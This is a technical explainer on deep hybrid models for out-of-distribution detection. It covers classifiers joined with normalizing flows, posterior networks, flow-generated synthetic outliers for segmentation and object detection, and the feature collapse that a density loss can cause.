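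The linear layer turns h into ten logits. If the softmax gives the true class, "horse", a probability of 0.7, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36.

The flow maps h to a vector z of the same length. Under a standard Gaussian in 640 dimensions, log p(z) = −588 − ‖z‖²/2. If ‖z‖² is 640, its expected value when the flow fits well, log p(z) is −908. If the flow's log-determinant is 500, log p(h) is −908 + 500 = −408. With Cao and Zhang's density weight of 0.06, the second loss term is then 0.06 × 408 = 24.5.

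Backpropagation sends the gradient of the first term through the linear layer to h and the gradient of the second term through the flow to h. The two gradients add up at h and continue through the encoder. Each training step averages the gradients over a batch of 64 images, updates all weights with SGD, and then applies spectral normalization to the encoder. Training takes 200 passes through the training data. Cao and Zhang report that each step takes 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as a step for the plain classifier.

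### One image through testing

When the trained model receives a photograph of a fox, a class from CIFAR-100, the encoder computes h in a single forward pass. The linear layer might output "dog" with a probability of 0.95. The flow computes z and the log-determinant, which together give log p(h). If log p(h) is typically around −400 for ID images and is −700 for the fox, a threshold of −500 flags the fox as OOD, however confident the classifier is. Testing takes only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as for the plain classifier, because the weights are fixed and need no further normalization.

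Cao and Zhang's prediction algorithm can return either p(x), for which it uses the flow's p(h), or p(y|x)·p(x), where p(y|x) is the highest softmax probability. They call the output "uncertainty", although a high value means that the input is familiar. The product makes sense for deciding whether to trust the label, but as an OOD score it penalises ambiguous ID images. For example, a photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog may have ordinary features and still leave the classifier undecided. Its p(x) is high, as it should be for an ID image, but the product is lower because the label is doubtful.

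The choice probably matters little in practice. With ten classes, the highest softmax probability is at least 0.1, so the factor p(y|x) can lower the log score by at most ln 10 = 2.3. Log densities in 640 dimensions can easily differ by far more, and OpenHybrid's margin was 80. For the fox, the product score would be −700.05 instead of −700. Cao and Zhang used only the flow's density in their OOD tests, and Schlumbom did the same when he rebuilt the model. Cao and Zhang specify no threshold, so a user has to set one from held-out ID images.

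### What Cao and Zhang leave open

Cao and Zhang reported perfect detection on every benchmark but released no code, so anyone trying to check the result has to fill gaps in their description. Schlumbom identified several of these gaps.

Cao and Zhang do not make clear where in the network the flow takes its features. The output of the last residual block has 8 × 8 × 640 = 40,960 values and still records where in the image each feature occurred. The normalisation and ReLU that follow keep this size, but the ReLU removes the negative values. Averaging over the image then leaves 640 values without positions. Schlumbom mostly uses these averages, which need far less memory and drop background layout that has little to do with the class. Cao and Zhang's flow has hidden layers that are also 640 units wide, which is consistent with this choice but does not prove that they made it. The alternatives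 are unattractive for their size alone. With hidden layers of 640 units, a ten-block flow on 40,960 values would have about 528 million weights, over fourteen times as many as the classifier.

The hidden widths are also ambiguous. Cao and Zhang's *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection Supplementary Material* (2022) describes the flow as OpenHybrid's architecture with a hidden width of 640 instead of 256, but only OpenHybrid's first six blocks had a width of 256. The last four had 128. A flow on 640 features has about 12.3 million weights in its linear layers if all ten blocks use a width of 640, or 8.1 million if the last four keep 128.

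It is also unclear which optimizer trains the flow. The supplement describes SGD with Nesterov momentum, a learning rate that starts at 0.05 and drops three times, and a larger weight decay for the flow than for the rest. Read literally, this means SGD trains the flow too, but OpenHybrid had used Adam for it, and Schlumbom treats the question as unresolved. The choice changes what λ does. Under SGD, a λ of 0.06 also shrinks the gradient of the flow's own weights to 6%, so the flow learns more slowly. Under Adam, the flow takes steps of about the same size whatever λ is, while λ still has its full effect on an encoder trained with SGD. Schlumbom's default is to use Adam for the flow and SGD for the encoder and the linear layer. Unlike OpenHybrid's scheme, it updates both sets of weights in the same step, each with only its own optimizer.

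It is also unclear how the features are preprocessed before they enter the flow. OpenHybrid's description includes a logit transform, log(u/(1 − u)), which image flows use to map pixel values between 0 and 1 to the whole number line. But features have no upper limit, and a feature of 2.5 would require the logarithm of a negative number, so the transform cannot work unless the features are rescaled first. Neither group describes such a step, and Cao and Zhang say only that they use the same flow architecture.

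Cao and Zhang also don't state whether they divide the flow's loss by the number of features, as OpenHybrid did. For the horse above, the weighted density term is 24.5 without the division, about 70 times the cross-entropy. In bits per dimension, the same log density is 0.92, and the weighted term is only 0.055, about a seventh of the cross-entropy. A reader who uses the published λ = 0.06 therefore has to guess which convention applies, and the two choices give very different models.

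It is also unclear whether Cao and Zhang augmented the test images. They write that they apply flips and random crops to both the ID and the OOD datasets, but OOD images occur only at test time. This may just be loose wording. But if they padded and cropped the OOD test images and not the ID test images, artificial borders could have helped the model tell them apart.

Schlumbom and Frank (2025) have since published an implementation of the model in *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, so later researchers at least have a fully specified version to test.

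## Using the flow to count evidence or to generate training outliers

In a deep hybrid model, the class probabilities don't depend on the flow's density. The model still labels the fox "dog" with a probability of 0.95, and only a separate threshold catches the mistake. A designer can connect the flow and the classifier more closely by computing the class probabilities from the densities, so that an unfamiliar input gets roughly equal probabilities for all classes. Another option is to draw samples from the flow and train the classifier to give them roughly equal probabilities.

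### Densities as counts

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, turn densities into counts of training examples. Their model, PostNet, has an encoder that maps the input to a short vector z, and one flow per class c that models the density P(z|c). With N_c training examples of class c, the model computes

α_c = 1 + N_c · P(z|c)

The second term is a pseudo-count, the expected number of training examples of class c per unit of volume around z. The 1 is a prior count for every class. The α's are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean is the prediction, p_c = α_c/α_0, where α_0 is the sum of all the α's. The larger α_0 is, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around this mean.

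Suppose a cat-dog classifier has 1,000 training photographs of each class:

| Test photograph | P(z\|cat) | P(z\|dog) | α_cat | α_dog | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a cat | 0.099 | 0.001 | 100 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Animal that could be either | 0.05 | 0.05 | 51 | 51 | 0.50 |
| Airplane | 0.000099 | 0.000001 | 1.099 | 1.001 | 0.52 |

The airplane's features are 99 times as probable for a cat as for a dog, the same ratio as for the clear cat, so Bayes' rule alone would give both pictures a 0.99 probability of "cat". But the airplane's pseudo-counts add up to only 0.1, so the prior counts dominate and bring the prediction close to 0.5. The ambiguous animal also gets 0.5, but its α_0 is 102, compared with 2.1 for the airplane, so α_0 can be used to tell the two cases apart.

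PostNet needs no separate density loss. For an input with correct class y, training minimises

ψ(α_0) − ψ(α_y) − ε · H(α)

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large values. The first two terms are the expected cross-entropy, the average classification loss over class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. H is the entropy of that distribution, and subtracting it favours more spread-out distributions. The group sets ε to 0.00001 and reports that the results depend little on it.

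If there are two classes, and the correct one has a pseudo-count of b while the other has none, the expected cross-entropy is exactly 1/(1 + b). It falls from 1 at b = 0 to 0.1 at b = 9, so the label loss itself trains the flow to raise the density of the correct class. Each density integrates to one, so the total pseudo-count of a class over the feature space is fixed at N_c. Raising the pseudo-count around the training examples therefore lowers it elsewhere.

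This loss gives a weak training signal where the density is very low. Raising b from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the density by ten but lowers the loss only from 0.999 to 0.990, whereas −log p(h) would fall by 2.3. Training can therefore stall if the encoder places its features where the flows have almost no density. This is probably why PostNet needs batch normalization, which standardises the features before they reach the flows. When Charpentier and colleagues fitted the flows to a frozen encoder, omitting this layer cut accuracy from 98.4% to 15.1%.

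With C classes and N training examples, α_0 = C + N · p(z), where p(z) is the overall density of the features. As an OOD score, α_0 therefore ranks inputs exactly as the density does. Any gain over density scoring must come from how the new loss shapes the features or from the class probabilities.

The group measured OOD detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking again scores 1, but chance level is the share of ID inputs in the test set, so the values are not comparable with AUROCs. On Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 measurements per example, the group trained on nine classes and held out two. PostNet scored 0.887, and an ensemble of ordinary networks scored 0.506. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, SVHN as OOD data and a VGG16 encoder, PostNet scored 0.777. Dropout, which averages one network's predictions over runs with different units randomly switched off, scored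 0.536. PostNet was also slightly more accurate than dropout on CIFAR-10, at 84.9% against 82.8%.

On CIFAR-10, however, the highest class probability was a better score than α_0. It reached 0.802 with VGG16 and also beat α_0 with the three other encoders tested. The class probabilities depend on the density through the prior counts, and they also reflect how the evidence is split between the classes.

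The ablations on Sensorless Drive support joint training. Fitting the flows to a frozen encoder lowered the score from 0.887 to 0.718, with about the same accuracy. Replacing the expected cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy lowered the score to 0.826, and removing the flows lowered it to 0.312. These comparisons don't depend on a threshold, so they are better evidence than OpenHybrid's F-scores. But Sensorless Drive is a small tabular dataset, and a later study tested separate training of such models more broadly.

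### One flow for all classes

PostNet has to evaluate as many flows as there are classes. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replace them with a single flow and a linear layer. The linear layer outputs ordinary class probabilities χ, and the flow determines how much they count:

n = N_H · P(z)

p = (n_prior · χ_prior + n · χ) / (n_prior + n)

If the cat-dog classifier has a uniform prior with n_prior = 2 and its linear layer outputs 0.99 for "cat", the model predicts 0.98 when n = 100 and 0.52 when n = 0.1, as before. This model, NatPN, has the same parts as a deep hybrid model, but its prediction also depends on the density. Its classification loss is again the expected cross-entropy minus an entropy term. The same method can also handle regression and predict counts, using other distributions in place of the Dirichlet.

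NatPN needs the factor N_H, which its designers call the certainty budget, because a density depends on the scale and number of the features. Doubling every feature in H dimensions divides the density by 2^H. In the earlier horse example, the log density of 640 features was −408. Multiplying e^(−408) by 50,000, the number of training images, still gives practically zero, so a PostNet with such features would return the prior for every image. Both models therefore use short feature vectors, and NatPN's designers found that increasing N_H with the dimension helped. PostNet's results worsened when the dimension was too high. These models avoid the density weight λ, but their users have to choose the feature dimension, the prior and, for NatPN, the budget.

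Under mild conditions on the encoder and the flow, NatPN's evidence n is also guaranteed to approach zero as almost any input is scaled up, and the prediction returns to the prior. By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 on such inputs. But both results concern only inputs extremely far from the training data. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar animal to nearly the same features as a cat, a problem known as feature collapse, the flow will still count the training cats as evidence.

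### Generated patches in street scenes

A flow can also generate samples that resemble the training data, by drawing z from the Gaussian and applying the inverse map. Samples that lie just outside the training data can serve as artificial outliers for the classifier. Earlier work generated these with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce samples that a second network can't tell from real data. *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (2020) replaced the GAN with a flow and applied the idea to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* (Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a method named NFlowJS.

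For each training image, the procedure selects a random rectangle x_c, samples a patch of the same size from the flow, and pastes the patch over the rectangle. With x′ for the resulting image, U for the uniform distribution over classes, and an outlier weight μ, the two losses are

classifier: −Σ_original log p(y | x′) + μ Σ_pasted JS(U, p(y | x′))

flow: −log p(x_c) + μ Σ_pasted JS(U, p(y | x′))

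The sums run over the original and the pasted pixels. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability. The flow models pixels rather than the classifier's features, so its density loss does not train the encoder. The outlier loss does and, unlike the losses of a deep hybrid model, it directly rewards separating the pasted patches from ordinary scenery.

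The flow's two loss terms push its samples in opposite directions. The density term pulls them towards the training data, because any probability the flow assigns to other patches leaves less for the real ones. If a sample looks like ordinary road, the classifier confidently outputs "road" and the outlier term becomes large. The outlier term's gradient passes through the classifier into the pasted pixels and then into the flow's weights, which shifts the sample towards patches that leave the classifier undecided. Together, the two terms move the samples near the edge of the training data.

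The density term also favours samples all along this edge, because −log p(x_c) would be very large for any kind of real patch the flow left out. A GAN, by contrast, only has to produce convincing samples and can ignore whole regions of the data. However, this argument gives only the direction of the gradients, and a classifier can also be undecided about a real patch that lies between two classes, so the samples are not guaranteed to surround the data.

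Some samples inevitably contain normal scenery, which the classifier should classify confidently. Earlier methods used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution, which grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. With two classes, it rises from 1.61 at a confidence of 0.99 to 5.06 at 0.99999, so a few confidently classified pixels could overwhelm the classification loss. The Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only from 0.19 to 0.22 over the same range.

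Grcić and colleagues first train the classifier and the flow separately, then jointly at low learning rates. They set μ to 0.03, which does not worsen the segmentation of known classes. The flow is not needed at test time. The OOD score of a pixel is the same Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed after dividing the logits by a temperature of 2, and a low value marks the pixel as OOD. For a two-megapixel image, scoring adds 7.8 milliseconds to the network's 46.5. Because the method never compares densities at test time, the high densities that pixel flows assign to simple images do not directly harm it.

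Benchmarks for this task contain street scenes with unexpected objects, such as animals or lost cargo. The table gives the average precision (AP) followed by the false-positive rate (FPR), both as percentages. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve with OOD pixels as the positives. FPR is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector flags when it finds 95% of the OOD pixels. The first three datasets come from the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark and the last two from Fishyscapes.

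| Dataset (AP / FPR) | Softmax confidence | Density of features | SynBoost | NFlowJS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 28.0 / 72.1 | 37.5 / 70.8 | 56.4 / 61.9 | 56.9 / 34.7 |
| Obstacles | 15.7 / 16.6 | 0.8 / 46.4 | 71.3 / 3.2 | 85.5 / 0.4 |
| LostAndFound | 30.1 / 33.2 | 61.7 / 10.4 | 81.7 / 4.6 | 89.3 / 0.7 |
| LostAndFound subset | 1.8 / 44.9 | 4.3 / 47.2 | 43.2 / 15.8 | 39.4 / 9.0 |
| Static | 12.9 / 39.8 | 62.1 / 17.4 | 72.6 / 18.8 | 52.1 / 15.4 |

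The feature-density method scores pixels by density alone, using a generative model of a trained network's features. NFlowJS clearly beats it on four of the five datasets but has a lower average precision on Static. The methods use different networks, and Grcić's group trained on three street datasets for the SegmentMeIfYouCan tests, which may account for part of the gain. SynBoost trains on real outlier images and also reconstructs each scene, which makes it about twenty times slower than the plain network.

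Generated outliers are most useful where no suitable real ones exist. On aerial photographs of Brasília, with boats and harbours as the unknown classes, NFlowJS did better than the same method trained with objects pasted from ordinary photographs, which show objects from the wrong angle.

Newer methods have overtaken NFlowJS on one of the road-scene benchmarks. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) lists six methods, all trained with real outliers, that reach an average precision of 92% to 95% on that benchmark's obstacles. Three methods trained without outliers reach 87% to 89%. On LostAndFound, however, the survey's best value is 85.4%, below the 89.3% of NFlowJS. Many of the newer methods also use a stronger segmentation network, so these results do not show whether real or generated outliers are better.

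Follow-up work added the density back into the score. Grcić and Šegvić (2023), in *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data*, combine a generative and a discriminative score. *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023) tests such a hybrid with a small, fast network. The network did better than other methods that use synthetic outliers, but its performance dropped when it was trained on real ones. The paper attributes this to the network being too small for hybrid training.

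Kim, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, bring PostNet's evidence to segmentation. Their flow outputs two evidence values per pixel, one for ID and one for OOD, which are the parameters of a Beta distribution (a Dirichlet distribution for two classes). The loss is

cross-entropy + λ₁ · (expected cross-entropy − entropy) + λ₂ · variance loss

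where the variance loss ties the variance of the Beta distribution to the true OOD mask. The outliers are real objects pasted from COCO, a large photograph collection, and the segmentation network stays frozen, so the method gives up joint training of the encoder. Adding it to an existing detector changed the average precision only slightly, from 70.6% to 71.3% on the LostAndFound subset of Fishyscapes and from 96.9% to 96.3% on the obstacles.

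### Generated features in object detection

An object detector such as Faster R-CNN proposes boxes in an image and classifies the content of each. Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023), in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, generate outliers among the feature vectors of these boxes instead of among the pixels. They fit a Glow flow to the features h of known objects and minimise

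detection loss + λ · (−log p(h)) + μ · outlier loss

with λ = 0.0001 and μ = 0.1. The outlier loss starts only after the flow has trained for a fixed number of steps. From then on, the procedure samples, for example, 200 feature vectors from the flow and keeps the one with the lowest density. The classification head computes logits for this vector and for the real objects, and an energy function reduces each set of logits to one number, which is low when some class has a large logit. A small binary classifier then learns to separate real from generated features by their energies, and its cross-entropy is the outlier loss. At test time, the detector uses the energy as its score and needs no flow.

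Here the outliers end up at the edge mainly because the method selects the least likely samples. With too few samples to choose from, even the least likely one resembles a known object, and with too many it lies so far out that the head learns little about the boundary from it. Kumar and colleagues also tried moving samples down the density gradient until their average density fell to that of the least likely real object, but this worked less well.

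If the flow fits the features perfectly, its samples are distributed exactly like real features, so selecting the least likely of 200 gives a sample only about as unusual as one real object in 200. The head would then learn to reject rare but genuine objects. In practice, detection of known objects did not suffer, with a mean average precision of 51.8% compared with 51.35% for the plain detector.

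The main competitor, VOS, fits one Gaussian per class and samples from its low-density regions, but an unlikely cat may be a likely dog. The tests used PASCAL VOC, with 20 kinds of object, as ID data. The FPR@95 is again the share of OOD objects that pass:

| Method | FPR@95, COCO | FPR@95, OpenImages | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 48.2% | 52.7% | 2.4 hours |
| VOS, rejecting samples likely under another class | 45.6% | 48.0% | 7.4 hours |
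| Flow | 44.2% | 45.1% | 2.2 hours |

Nearly two thirds of the improvement over VOS comes from rejecting the unsuitable samples. This can be done without a flow, but the flow does it much faster. The AUROC on COCO rose only from 0.890 to 0.897. On video frames from BDD100K, a driving dataset, 76.7% of the OOD objects still went undetected, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method.

Generated features enter the network after the encoder, so the outlier half of the loss trains only the head and the flow. Generated pixels pass through the encoder and can change what it retains. This may explain why Grcić's group found feature-space outliers less effective for segmentation. The detection method also has more settings to tune: the two weights, the number of samples, how many to keep, and when to start. Kumar's group found that results got worse when μ was too high or when the flow had more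 than two coupling layers. They measured both effects on COCO, one of the two OOD test sets.

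## Why the density loss can collapse the features

In a deep hybrid model, the flow can lower the density loss, −log p(h), by modelling the encoder's features more accurately. The encoder can also lower it by producing features that are easier to model, and the easiest features are identical for all images. The density loss can therefore cause feature collapse, in which the encoder maps different inputs, including OOD inputs, to nearly the same features. The inputs then get nearly the same density, so no threshold can separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones.

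### A loss without a lowest value

Averaged over the training data, the density loss is

average of −log p(h) = H(h) + KL

where H(h) is the entropy of the features and KL, which is never negative, measures how far the flow's density is from their true distribution. If the encoder is fixed, the entropy is a constant. Training can then only reduce KL, and even a perfect flow cannot bring the loss below H(h).

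The flow can't avoid this limit by shrinking its own output, because the log-determinant penalises that. *Same Same But DifferNet* (2020) relies on this penalty when it detects defects by fitting a flow to features already extracted from images.

A trainable encoder can change H(h) itself. Suppose it multiplies all m features by a factor a < 1. The flow can keep its old fit by multiplying the features by 1/a and then applying its earlier map. The z's stay the same and the log-determinant grows, so the best attainable loss falls by

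m · ln(1/a)

This has no upper limit as a approaches zero, so the loss has no minimum.

For m = 640 and a = 1/2, the reduction is 640 · ln 2 = 444 nats. Multiplied by λ, that is 1.6 at λ = 0.0036 and 26.6 at Cao and Zhang's published λ of 0.06. A classifier that guesses among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so at λ = 0.06, halving the features once lowers the loss over eleven times as much as going from guessing to perfect classification. These figures assume that the density loss is summed over all features. If it is measured in bits per feature, as in OpenHybrid, halving the features lowers it by exactly 1 before weighting and by 0.06 after weighting at λ = 0.06.

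Training can reach this collapse in small alternating steps. Suppose the flow fits Gaussian features perfectly, so that ‖z‖² averages 640. If the encoder halves every feature's distance from its mean while the flow stays the same, ‖z‖² falls to 160 and log p(z) rises by 240. If the flow then doubles its stretch, ‖z‖² returns to 640 and log p(z) loses that 240, but the log-determinant rises by 444, for a net gain of 204. The encoder can then shrink the features again, and the two steps can repeat.

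An invertible encoder doesn't have this problem. Nalisnick and colleagues put a classifier on a flow whose log-determinant covers every layer, so shrinking in one layer cancels the gain from stretching in a later one. The deep hybrid model omits the encoder's volume factor, which Cao and Zhang assume to be close to 1, so its density loss doesn't penalize the encoder for shrinking the features.

Putting the volume factor back would not be enough, because training also determines what an encoder with fewer outputs than inputs discards. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (Sorrenson, Draxler and colleagues, 2023) analyses autoencoders whose likelihood includes this factor. The only lower bound on the loss is still the entropy of the data after projection onto the surface the decoder can reach, and training can change that surface. In a linear example from earlier work, the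 model projects all the data to a single point, where the entropy is minus infinity. Sorrenson's group also trained an autoencoder with a single latent number on points scattered around a sine curve. When the reconstruction loss had a low weight, the latent number recorded only the scatter, not the position along the curve.

The likelihood can also be unbounded even if the features don't shrink. If two features are always equal, the flow can compute their difference, which is zero for every training image, and multiply it by a very large factor. This leaves z unchanged and raises the log-determinant as far as the flow allows. The same happens whenever the features lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, even if the encoder is frozen.

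In practice, a flow can stretch the features only by a limited amount. A residual block can stretch any direction by less than a factor of 2, so ten blocks without extra scaling layers keep the log-determinant for 640 features below 640 · 10 · ln 2 ≈ 4,436. The loss therefore has a lower bound, but the bound is very low.

A similar failure occurs outside image classification. *Latent Diffusion Pretraining for Crystal Property Prediction* (2026) describes jointly training an encoder and a flow network without an objective that made the encoder retain information about the crystal. By epoch 50, the loss had fallen to 0.00017. The paper attributes this to the encoder collapsing to an almost constant output, which makes the flow's task trivial. The full method, which first trains the encoder to reconstruct atom types, coordinates and the lattice, with a regulariser on the features, did not show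 this behaviour.

### Two runs on either side of a threshold

When Schlumbom rebuilt the deep hybrid model and trained it on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.06, accuracy fell and the AUROCs were around 0.5. Smaller weights worked, and the change was abrupt. He and Frank attribute it to feature collapse. Schlumbom compared two runs of 40 epochs whose density weights differed by only 2%:

| | λ = 0.003594 | λ = 0.003672 |
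|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 0.745 | 0.500 |
| AUROC, SVHN | 0.946 | 0.549 |
| Final log-determinant | 0.12 | 1113 |
| Feature values, mean ± standard deviation | 0.008 ± 0.136 | 0.332 ± 0.184 |

Schlumbom argues that above the threshold the encoder concentrates the features to raise log p(z), while the log-determinant grows to compensate. The feature values clearly support this at larger weights, and were 0.963 ± 0.064 at λ = 0.1. His model divides each feature vector by its largest absolute entry, so no entry can exceed 1 in absolute value and the vectors can't all shrink to zero. Instead, nearly all entries of nearly all vectors approached 1, which is also a collapse to one point.

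Just above the threshold, the evidence is less clear, because the feature values are more spread out in the failed run than in the successful one. This spread is computed over all features and images together, so it could be large because the features differ from one another, even if each barely varies between images. The large log-determinant doesn't prove that the encoder shrank anything either. To stretch 640 features from a standard deviation of 0.184 to the base Gaussian's 1, a flow needs a log-determinant of about 640 · ln(1/0.184) = 1083, close to the 1113 that Schlumbom measured. The same calculation gives 1277 for the successful run, whose flow ended with a log-determinant of 0.12. The jump in the log-determinant may therefore largely reflect a flow that has begun to fit the scale of the features.

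That could also explain why the change is so abrupt. While the flow barely changes the scale, its density resembles a standard Gaussian, which is much wider than the features. Shrinking all features to zero would then lower the density loss by only about ‖h‖²/2 = 6 nats, or 0.02 after weighting. Once the flow fits the scale, each further halving of the features lowers the unweighted loss by 444 nats. If so, the successful run worked because its flow was still far from the best fit. Schlumbom did not test this, but training the same flow on a frozen encoder would show how much of the log-determinant comes from the flow alone.

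To test whether contracted features get higher densities, he took the CIFAR-10 test features of a well-performing model, moved every value halfway towards the mean of all values, and passed the result to the unchanged flow. The log densities rose noticeably. This confirms that the flow's gradient can favour contraction even in a model that has not collapsed. It also suggests a weakness at test time, since an unfamiliar image that activates all features only weakly could get a higher density than a typical training image.

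### Horizontal, vertical and diagonal stripes

To study the failure in two dimensions, Schlumbom made a synthetic dataset of 9 × 9 images filled with stripes. The stripes are one to four pixels wide and have random grey levels. Horizontal and vertical stripes are the two ID classes, and diagonal stripes are the OOD data. Individual pixel values carry no information about the class, so a model has to detect the direction of the edges.

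A very small network can solve this task. Schlumbom built one by hand from two 3 × 3 edge filters, one for each direction. It takes the absolute value of each filter's response and keeps the maximum over the image, which gives two features. These features classify the ID images perfectly and clearly separate the diagonal images from them. He then gave the same network random weights, attached a flow, and trained both on 2,500 images, with ten runs for each λ.

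At λ = 0.01, the encoder learned features like the handmade ones, and detection was nearly perfect. At λ = 1, the features collapsed and the classifier lost accuracy. The same network can represent a good solution, so limited capacity cannot explain the failure.

Collapse looked different on the stripes than on CIFAR-10. On the stripes, accuracy always dropped above the threshold, while the AUROC varied widely and was perfect in some runs. The log-determinant also changed only slightly at the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell to chance first, and accuracy dropped only at larger weights.

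The scaling formula shows that the density loss rewards shrinking the features, but it doesn't give the point at which training fails. Halving two features lowers the density loss by 2 · ln 2 = 1.39 nats, or 0.014 after weighting by λ = 0.01. The CIFAR-10 model still worked when halving its features would have lowered the weighted loss by 1.6, assuming a flow that fitted the features. The point of failure must therefore also depend on the learning rates, the flow's flexibility and the difficulty of the classification task.

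### Why a very small weight also fails

At λ = 0, the flow receives no gradient, so its density carries no information about the training data. With SGD, a small positive λ makes the flow learn slowly, and it may not fit the features before training ends.

Schlumbom trains the flow with Adam, whose step size hardly depends on λ, but also applies weight decay, which adds 0.0016 times each weight to its gradient before Adam rescales it. As λ falls, the density gradient shrinks but the decay term does not, so the updates increasingly push the flow's weights towards zero. A residual block with zero weights returns its input unchanged, so the log density approaches −588 − ‖h‖²/2, which depends only on the length of the feature vector h and not on where the training features lie.

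Detection did get worse at very small weights in the experiments. Schlumbom attributes the drop in AUROC on the stripes to the flow being unable to learn the features within 160 epochs. On CIFAR-10, detection of SVHN was best just below the collapse threshold and worsened as λ decreased. Detection of CIFAR-100 kept improving as λ decreased, then worsened when λ was near zero.

The density loss rewards shrinking volumes, so a larger λ should make the encoder worse at preserving them. This conflicts with a different explanation from Cao and Zhang, that a small λ may stop the encoder from approximately preserving volumes.

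### How adversarial are the two losses?

Schlumbom and Frank call the relationship between the classifier and the density estimator adversarial. The term applies less literally here than to a GAN, where one network raises a loss that another lowers. Here every update is meant to reduce the same weighted sum of losses, and the encoder and the flow are both trained to lower the density loss. The conflict arises in the encoder's weights when the gradients of the two losses at h point in different directions.

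Uniform shrinking need not conflict with classification, because if the encoder halves the features, the linear layer can double its weights and produce the same logits. In practice, the linear layer needs time to adapt and weight decay penalises its larger weights, so classification can get worse during training.

A classifier can perform well even when its features collapse to an extreme degree. Suppose the encoder maps all training images of each class to one point, with a different point for each of the ten classes. The linear layer can then classify every training image correctly with high confidence, and a sufficiently flexible flow can make the density loss arbitrarily low. If the encoder also maps foxes to the point for dogs, neither loss changes, because there are no foxes in the training data.

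Some of this merging is useful for classification. *Feature Collapse* (Laurent, 2023) uses the term for a learner giving the same features to things that play the same role in a task. In a simple language task, this was accompanied by better generalisation. Giving two dogs the same features helps a classifier, but an OOD detector also needs an out-of-distribution fox to get different features.

"Adversarial" is therefore a fair description of training above the threshold, where the density loss reduces accuracy on both datasets. But the term is misleading if it suggests that the right balance between the losses would remove the problem. With a flexible enough flow, the weighted loss has no minimum at *any* positive λ, and it can keep falling even when the training data are classified perfectly. A small λ works because it keeps the pull towards collapse weak during training.

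### What removes the incentive

Stopping the flow's gradient at h prevents the density loss from shrinking the features, but also from improving them, which was the supposed benefit of joint training. The labels can still cause collapse, since the encoder may discard whatever distinguishes a fox from a dog. According to Sorrenson and colleagues, most earlier flows with a bottleneck avoid their version of the problem in a similar way, by learning the projection before the density.

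Using separate optimizers does not remove the incentive to collapse the features. It changes how fast each part of the model learns, but the density loss still updates the encoder in both OpenHybrid and Schlumbom's version.

Bounding the features prevents only some kinds of collapse. Dividing each feature vector by its largest entry prevents uniform shrinking. Without any such normalisation, Schlumbom's model reached an AUROC of only 0.21 on CIFAR-100, but the run at λ = 0.1 collapsed even with it. The normalised vectors also lie on the surface of a cube, which has one dimension fewer than the feature space, so the density is unbounded in principle even with a frozen encoder. Batch normalisation without a learned scale would keep the variance of every feature at 1, but all 640 features could still become copies of one another.

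The spectral bound c doesn't prevent shrinking either, because it limits how much a layer can stretch its input but sets no minimum stretch for the whole network. Lowering c from 3 to 0.95 reduced the standard deviation of Schlumbom's features from 0.204 to 0.042.

Adding random noise to h before it enters the flow would put a lower bound on the density loss, because the encoder can't shrink noise added after it. Schlumbom adds noise to the pixels instead, and the encoder can shrink that noise along with the rest of the input. However, the bound can be very low. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, shrinking 640 independent features from a standard deviation of 1 to zero still lowers the density loss by about 1,480 nats. Weighted by λ = 0.0036, that is a reduction of 5.3, more than twice the cross-entropy of guessing among ten classes.

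A reconstruction loss forces the encoder to retain information, as in the crystal model. For linear autoencoders on noisy data, Sorrenson's group proves that a high enough reconstruction weight prevents the collapse. Nonlinear autoencoders can still lower the entropy by bending the surface onto which they project the data, so the group also had to change how it estimates the volume factor. Reconstruction also has drawbacks for OOD detection. It needs an extra decoder, and features that can reproduce an image must keep its background and fine texture. Much of that detail made flows on pixels fail.

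Schlumbom suggests borrowing methods from self-supervised learning, where networks learn features without labels and also risk producing the same output for every image. That field has methods to prevent this, but he did not test any of them in a deep hybrid model.

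## Whether feature density can stand for input density

Cao and Zhang leave the encoder's volume factor out of the density loss because they expect spectral normalization to keep it close to 1. If they are right, the encoder can't lower this loss much by shrinking the features, and the density of the features, p(h), nearly equals the density of the image, p(x).

### From bounded layers to preserved volumes

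The argument assumes that natural images lie on a smooth surface of m dimensions inside the much larger space of pixel values. If the encoder maps this surface to feature space without merging any points, then

p(x) = p(h) · V(x)

where V(x) is the factor by which the encoder stretches a small patch of the surface around x. It is the product of m singular values of the encoder's Jacobian and plays the same role as the determinant in a flow. Computing it for images takes too long, so Cao and Zhang look for an encoder with V ≈ 1.

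They start from a single residual block, x + g(x), where g multiplies distances by at most β < 1. The block as a whole then multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − β and 1 + β, and d blocks in a row multiply it by a factor between (1 − β)^d and (1 + β)^d. A map with limits on both sides is bi-Lipschitz. If every distance changes by a factor between 1/L and L, so does each of the m singular values, and therefore

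L^(−m) ≤ V(x) ≤ L^m

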